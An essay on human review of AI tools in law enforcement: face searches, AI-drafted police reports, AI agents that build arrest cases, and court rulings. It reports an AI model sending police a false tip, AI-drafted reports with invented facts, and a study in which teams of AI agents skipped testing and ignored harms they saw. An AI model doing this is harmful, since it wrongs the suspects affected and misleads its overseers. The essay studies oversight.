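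The Dutch tax administration, the Belastingdienst, shows what can happen without such a test. In August 2025 the data protection authority told the responsible minister that the administration had more than 100 tools for selecting taxpayers (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, 2025). For over half of them, the selection criteria were based on general experience or had no documented grounds. In some cases nobody reviewed the selection, or the administration did not know whether anyone did. The law does not always require review at that stage, for example if being selected has no significant effect. The authority asked for a plan to check every existing tool, and each new one before use. In its reply, the Belastingdienst listed the authority's concerns, including that it had not always been able to demonstrate meaningful human intervention.

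Green's approach makes the agency responsible for testing, since it can run tests that a defendant can't. But an agency that wants the tool will be tempted to plant easy errors, so somebody else should choose them. Reviewers who do well in a test may also not keep it up. Judges in Kentucky gradually went back to their old habits after the state introduced risk scores, so monitoring matters as much as the first experiment. Finally, a ban on unproven tools leaves police with tips and eyewitnesses, which nobody has tested in the same way. The fairest test would compare the tool and its reviewers with whatever the police do now.

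Green leaves the meaning of "improves" to the context. For a face search, the test should count innocent people separately from missed offenders.

### Cost, delay and unsolved crimes

Careful face review is fairly cheap. If two analysts each spent ten minutes on each of the 1,450 candidates in the worked example, they would need about 483 hours between them, or twelve working weeks. At an assumed $60 an hour, that comes to $29,000 for 1,000 searches, while Detroit paid Williams $300,000 over one arrest. Independent evidence costs more, because detectives must apply for phone records, visit banks and interview people, though they would have to do much of that work anyway to win at trial.

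Delay is a serious objection when a suspect is about to leave or hurt someone. That urgency justifies a brief stop or a watch on a house with less evidence than an arrest would need. The objection is weak in most of the wrongful arrests described earlier. Police arrested Williams 15 months after the theft, and Dillon's file had no new entries for six months before the warrant request.

The hardest objection is that some crimes will go unsolved. In the worked example, requiring phone records loses about 40 of 405 offenders but clears 297 innocent people, and most people would accept that. But phones don't always leave useful records. If police could find independent evidence against only half of the offenders, they would have to leave about 200 alone for the time being, including some who will offend again. Police would keep these leads and could act on them if more evidence turned up, though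 in some victims' cases none ever would.

Arresting the wrong person also leaves the crime unsolved. While police in Jacksonville Beach pursued Dillon, they apparently never asked for the order records that might have led them to the man who had approached the girl. Detroit reduces the conflict between solving crimes and preventing wrongful arrests by allowing face searches only for violent crimes and the most serious home invasions, so the theft that led to Williams's arrest would no longer qualify. The crimes that still qualify do the most harm if they go unsolved, but they also give detectives the strongest reason to look for more evidence.

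## When an AI agent recommends the enforcement action

An AI agent is a system, built on a language model, that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In Pat's case, an agent could run the face search, choose Pat from the candidate list, look up Pat's address and past arrests, write up the evidence and recommend an arrest. The detective would then receive a written case for arresting Pat instead of just a name.

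### What agencies use in late 2026

Most tools that recommend enforcement are simpler than AI agents. Britain's IPIC tool for immigration cases and Spain's VioGén both take data about a person and return a recommendation or a score. An agent chooses its next step based on what it has just found, so it may search different records in two similar cases.

The best-documented use of language models in policing is report writing. Draft One, from the body-camera company Axon, transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and drafts an account of the incident, which the officer edits and approves. Hundreds of American police departments use it, according to *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026). Draft One performs one fixed task, so it is hardly an agent, but prosecutors and judges rely on the reports it drafts.

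Arizona's state police write reports with a rival product, Truleo. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) quotes a testimonial that Truleo analysed a department's case files and "even recommended investigative next steps". A product that does this is closer to being an agent. But the testimonial is a sales claim, and it doesn't show how often detectives follow the suggestions or how many of the suggestions are good.

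ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, uses a language model to summarise and translate tips from the public, according to the AI inventory that the Department of Homeland Security published in January 2026. *404 Media* reported the same month that ICE also has a tool called ELITE, which maps possible targets for deportation and scores how likely each address is to be current. *Tax Notes* reported in November 2025 that the US Internal Revenue Service was introducing AI agents in its legal, appeals and taxpayer advocate offices. Those offices mainly handle disputes and complaints, and do not choose whom to audit.

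These tools draft, summarise, rank and suggest, but none is known to take a case from the first search to a recommended arrest. An enforcement agency could probably build one that does, since software companies already let agents work unattended for hours. Most of the evidence on how people would review such an agent's work currently comes from related fields.

### Evidence the reviewer never sees

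A face analyst looks at the same two photographs that the software compared, but someone reviewing an agent's case sees only what the agent put in the file. Suppose an agent opens 40 records about Pat and cites six. A reviewer could confirm that all six citations are accurate without learning that one of the other 34 records places Pat in hospital on the night of the robbery.

The agent also makes many small choices that nobody reviews, such as which spelling of a name to search for, or whether two records with the same date of birth belong to one person. If a case involves 30 such choices and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all 30 right in 74% of cases. Many of the mistakes would be harmless, but the reviewer can't tell which without repeating the work.

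Some of the evidence may also be less independent than it looks. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model had been assigned to invent example tasks and carry them out on random web pages. A police AI agent that found such a tip on file might count it as corroboration, and the human reviewer would then see two sources that agreed.

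Finally, the agent gives fluent reasons for its recommendation. In the experiments on predictive policing, explanations did not help officers tell good advice from bad. Chenglei Si and colleagues found a similar problem with language models when they asked 80 online workers to check factual claims in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023). Workers who read a model's explanations were faster than those who used search results, and about as accurate overall, but they relied on the model too much when its explanation was wrong. Having the model argue both sides reduced this over-reliance, but people still did no better than with search results alone.

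### Four reviewers and 400 cases

Suppose an agent recommends 400 actions a day, and four officials each spend six hours a day reviewing them. Each official would have 3.6 minutes a case and would review 100 cases a day, compared with about 60 for the Australian passport officers and about 11 for each post in Germany's passenger unit.

The table adds up what a reviewer might do, with invented but modest times for each task.

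| Work on each case | Minutes per case | Cases four reviewers can finish | Reviewers needed for 400 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the agent's summary | 2 | All 400 | 3 |
| Also open ten cited records | 12 | 120 | 14 |
| Also search for facts that point the other way | 27 | 53 | 30 |
| Also watch half an hour of video | 57 | 25 | 64 |

A reviewer can read the summary and open one or two of the ten records in 3.6 minutes. The reviewer can notice contradictions within the summary in that time, but not information it leaves out.

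High volume also makes a low error rate harmful. If 5% of the agent's recommendations are wrong, it makes 20 wrong recommendations a day. If reviewers catch half of them, the state still acts against ten people a day by mistake, or about 2,500 in a year of 250 working days.

A reviewer doesn't need an hour to approve a parking fine, and an agency that handles many minor penalties could reasonably spend most of its reviewers' time on the few cases that threaten someone's liberty. But it would have to decide which cases those are before the agent fills the review queue.

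### Police reports drafted from audio

Draft One is useful evidence because officers who were present at the events review its drafts every day. According to the digital rights group EFF, Draft One works only from the words in the recording, not the video. If an officer saw a knife on a table and nobody mentioned it, the draft will omit the knife unless the officer adds it.

Some known errors could have changed a case. Fradella and White describe an Australian test on a past incident, in which the draft said that someone with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. In the recording, the woman said there had been "no threats or anything like that". Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion* reports that prosecutors in King County, Washington, refused to accept AI-assisted narratives in 2024, citing a Draft One report that wrongly placed an officer at the scene. *Responsible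 AI in criminal justice* (2026) reports that another tool, a prototype for writing witness statements, described a woman as having "average height and brown hair" although nobody had described her in the interview. It also warns that using a language model to correct a transcript can introduce new errors.

People caught these errors, so these cases don't show how many others get through. In 2025, an error that did get through affected a decision to ban fans of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match in Birmingham. The police had cited an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place, though officers could have checked the fixture in a minute. The chief constable later traced the mistake to Microsoft Copilot.

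The criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues tested whether supervisors could identify AI-assisted reports. They gave 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One, to 92 officers of sergeant's rank or above who had approved reports for an average of 22 years. According to the ACLU, which opposes these tools, the officers did no better than chance at picking out the AI-assisted reports. They rated those reports as less accurate, enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to the 36th, but approved both kinds at the same rate.

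The accuracy result is fairly weak statistically (p = 0.038, on one of five measures), and the ratings measure how accurate a report seemed, not how many errors it contained. The approval rate matters more for human review, because these supervisors apparently had some sense that the AI-assisted reports were less accurate but did not send more of them back.

Careful checking also uses up the time that the software saves. EFF reports that police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial, partly because officers had to spend time reviewing the drafts. An earlier study by Adams and colleagues, with 85 officers and 755 reports, found no time savings either. Officers in Lafayette, Indiana, had trouble with Form One, a simpler Axon tool that fills in forms. One officer complained that a 30-second form now took three minutes because of errors in names and number plates, according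 to the technology site Techdirt.

These complaints are partly encouraging, because they suggest that officers were reading the drafts. But a police department that bought the software to save time will be tempted to shorten the review. Most American departments also lack the staff to evaluate such tools themselves, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*.

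### Two rulings in Arizona

In the Arizona drink-driving case, the court released the suspect because of a disclaimer in an AI-assisted report. A state trooper had stopped the driver on 29 October 2026 for allegedly doing 100 miles an hour, and reported a smell of alcohol, open containers in the car and six out of six signs of intoxication. The report ended with the disclaimer, which stated that Truleo had helped to generate it and that the content reflected the officer's "own observations and recollections".

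Daniel Fenzel, the court commissioner who heard the case, said he was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether generative AI had written the allegations, so he could not find probable cause, but he left prosecutors free to continue the case. According to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026), state police policy requires the trooper to check each draft against video and other evidence, and a supervisor to review it. Fenzel could not tell from the disclaimer what either of them had checked.

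Fenzel made a similar complaint about a Draft One report on an arrest in the town of Gilbert on 12 November. He found no probable cause for a charge of aggravated assault, mainly because the report recorded no specific threats and no movement towards the alleged victim, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026). He found probable cause for two lesser charges but gave the evidence limited weight because he knew so little about the software's part in the report.

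Both rulings come from one commissioner at an early stage of a case, and other courts need not follow them. They are also open to criticism, because an officer who signs an accurate report takes responsibility for it even if AI wrote it. And an officer who had concealed the use of AI would probably have kept the suspect in custody, so rulings like these give officers a reason to hide it unless the law requires disclosure.

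County prosecutors responded with a standard disclaimer in an email, which Grigg (2026) covers in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*. In it, the officer states, in substance, that AI was "solely an administrative writing aid" used for grammar, organisation and clarity, and that every fact came from the officer's own investigation. That would be a doubtful description of a report that Draft One wrote from a recording before the officer typed anything. The disclaimer is also the same in every case, so a judge would learn more from a record of which sentences the software wrote and which ones the officer changed.

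Since January 2026, California has required police to disclose when they use AI to write a report and to keep the first draft for as long as the final report. Researchers could compare both versions with the video and count the errors officers correct. EFF concluded in 2025 that nobody could meaningfully audit Draft One because of how Axon designed it.

The stakes are highest in minor cases. Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, points out that these cases involve little investigation, so the police report largely determines the charge and whether the person stays in jail. Most defendants then plead guilty without anyone testing the report at trial.

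### How often people approve an agent's requests

The largest body of data on people who supervise agents comes from programmers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked its user for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the figure alone does not show that users were careless.

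Anthropic also measured how often people catch errors. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a study but not which behaviour it measured. During each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

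Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most manual approvals with that automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. The comparison also omits how many safe commands each side would have blocked. This matters because a check that blocks too much would soon become unusable.

The 13.6% figure should not be applied to police officers. An officer knows that an arrest harms someone, has legal training, and may have to defend the decision in court. But a programmer often finds out quickly when a command has broken something, whereas an official who approves a wrong penalty may never hear about it. The decline during a session is more likely to carry over, because it is consistent with the face-matching experiments, in which people missed more mismatches when mismatches were rare. Officials with 100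 cases a day would reach their 50th by mid-shift.

Users behaved differently when Claude Code showed them a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. They may have done so because they wanted something else, not because they spotted errors, but they were at least reading the plans. An agency could try having a detective approve the agent's plan before the agent starts, including which records it will search and what would clear the suspect. The detective could then notice that the plan didn't include asking the hospital.

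### Who is responsible in a team of agents

Companies increasingly divide work among several AI agents, and an enforcement agency might use one to search records, one to match identities and one to draft the case. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested how such teams handle safety. In one task, either a single agent or a team of nine was asked to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but it was impossible to meet both targets.

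Teams of agents sacrificed safety more often than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the two weakest. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's good behaviour when working alone therefore does not predict how a team of its copies will behave.

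Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system and more likely to ignore harmful results they saw or treat them as somebody else's job. In the sepsis task, differences in testing, discovering harm and trying to fix it accounted statistically for 84% of the gap. The link was weaker in the news task. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with giving one agent responsibility for the whole system's safety and authority to change any part of it.

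The experiments used only Anthropic's models and included no human reviewers or police work. But the work was divided much as it was in Alain Vizcay Osorio's case, where a detective, a judge and a grand jury each handled part of the decision. In a team of AI agents working for the police, each could do its part correctly while none checked whether Pat had an alibi. The study suggests giving one official responsibility for the whole case, with power to stop it, instead of adding another agent to comment on the draft.

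### Is the recommendation already the decision?

Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, an automated output can itself be the decision if those who receive it draw on it strongly. If a European immigration office followed 98% of an agent's recommendations, it could argue that the agent is accurate. A lawyer for someone facing removal could reply that reviewers spend an average of 3.6 minutes on each case, which is too short for anyone to consider all the relevant data. If the court agreed with the lawyer, the office would need a law that authorises automated decisions.

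Agents make this harder because they produce a recommendation in many steps, and an agency could describe each step as mere preparation. It could say that the agent only selected a file, matched two records, summarised them and ranked the result, and that an official then made the decision. In SCHUFA, the court refused to let two organisations escape Article 22 by splitting a decision between them. It would be odd to let one organisation escape it by splitting a decision among programs, though no ruling has yet settled the point.

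A court could look for the earliest step that nearly always determines the outcome, and ask whether a person took a meaningful part at that step or afterwards. If an agent wrongly merges Pat's record with a convicted robber's, and everyone afterwards relies on the merged record, an official's careful reading of the summary does not correct the decision. But almost any step can decide the outcome in some case. Agencies would need to know in advance which steps a person must check, and a test applied years later in court gives them little guidance.

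The judgment on airline passenger data points to a stricter approach, because it ruled out systems that change their own criteria and so might produce results a reviewer can't understand. Even an agent that never retrains itself may apply different criteria in each case, depending on what it finds. The ruling covers only passenger data, but its reasoning would make it hard to select people for enforcement using an agent that decides for itself what to look at.

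British arrest law adds a separate limit. A constable's suspicion may rest on an entry in a police database but not on a superior's order. An agent's bare instruction to arrest Pat resembles an order. A recommendation that sets out the evidence is more like the database entry, so a constable who read and believed it might have lawful grounds for arrest even if the agent had left out the alibi.

### Who can swear to the affidavit

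The US Constitution requires a warrant to be supported by an oath or affirmation, which only a person can give. An officer may swear to information from others, including colleagues and informants, but the judge must be able to assess its source and reliability.

This arrangement works less well when an agent writes the draft. If the draft falsely states that a witness identified Pat, and the officer believes it, nobody has lied, and *Franks v. Delaware* covers only deliberate or reckless falsehoods. The Supreme Court warned in that case that police can't avoid the rule by passing one officer's deliberate lie through another who doesn't know it is false. But an agent isn't an officer, and courts have no established way to treat its output as a deliberate or reckless statement.

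Defendants would therefore have to show that the *officer* was reckless to rely on the draft. Records of earlier errors would help, as would a log showing that the officer signed 12 affidavits in ten minutes. A simpler rule would let officers swear only to facts they have checked in the original record and require the affidavit to name that record. The detective would then have to open the witness's statement before swearing to its contents. Judge Meredith's ruling in Osorio's lawsuit already suggests that an agent's bare conclusion is not enough for an arrest.

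### Safeguards that still work

Linking each claim to its source makes checking faster and exposes invented facts. An agency could test whether reviewers use the links by planting false claims and counting how many reviewers open the link. But the links lead only to evidence the agent cited. To find omissions, the agency also needs a log of every search the agent ran and every record it opened, and it must give someone time to read that log.

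Sampling can show how often the agent is wrong. If the four reviewers in the example fully examined 20 randomly chosen cases a day, they would cover 400 in four working weeks. Finding 20 wrong ones would put the true error rate between about 3% and 8%. But the full reviews would take 1,140 of the reviewers' 1,440 minutes each day, leaving 47 seconds for each of the other cases. Sampling also doesn't help people outside the sample until the agency fixes the fault. It is suitable for letters the agency can correct and small debts it can repay, but not for arrests.

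Limiting how many actions the agent can propose protects everyone in the queue. If a proper review takes 57 minutes, the agency should let the agent propose no more than 25 actions a day, or hire more reviewers. The limit gives up much of the speed that makes agents attractive, so managers will be tempted to raise it before they add staff. A legislature could prevent that by tying the number of recommendations to the number of trained reviewers on duty.

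There is a good case for barring AI agents from recommending arrest, detention, forced entry or removal from the country. An agent could still collect records and list inconsistencies, but an official would have to form the suspicion and write the reasons. It is plausible that an official who has to build the case is more likely to notice a gap than one who reads a persuasive argument for it, but nobody has tested this with police officers and AI agents. An agency could evade the ban by calling its agent's recommendations "leads", so auditors would need to check how often officers act on leads without finding further evidence.

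### Agents that look for alibis

Agents could also improve review. In several wrongful arrests, nobody looked for existing evidence that would have cleared the suspect, such as Angela Lipps's bank records. For every case, an agent could list checks for such evidence within minutes and flag the file if no one had asked the suspect where they were at the time of the crime.

An AI agent could also compare the draft affidavit with the case file and point out what is missing. In Robert Dillon's case, it might have flagged the distance to his home and the unsuccessful search for his cars. It would have needed a recording of the call to flag his denial, which allegedly never reached the file. It could also find records like those that helped child-welfare staff in Allegheny County catch their software's errors, and give them to reviewers who don't have time to search. In Anthropic's experiment,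 the automated check did not get worse as the session went on.

Officials might treat a clean result from the checking agent as proof. An agent that finds no alibi may not have had access to the records that contain one, and if the same model built the case, it may repeat its own mistakes. The agency could reduce this risk by letting the checking agent delay or stop an action but never approve one. A false alarm would then take some time to resolve, and the official would still have to investigate even if the agent missed an alibi.

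Privacy is another limit. Bank, phone and hospital records can clear an innocent person, but searching the records of everyone on a candidate list would itself be intrusive, and American police often need a warrant to get them. Pat might gladly hand over a hospital record to avoid arrest, so an agent could prompt the detective to ask Pat first and search only the records that Pat's answer makes relevant.

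Police could test the idea on closed cases. Researchers would hide an alibi or a contradictory record in each of several hundred files, and have detectives review some alone and others with a checking agent. They would count how many hidden facts each group found and how many sound cases each wrongly stopped. They should also include files with an alibi the agent cannot access, to see whether detectives stop looking when the agent finds nothing.
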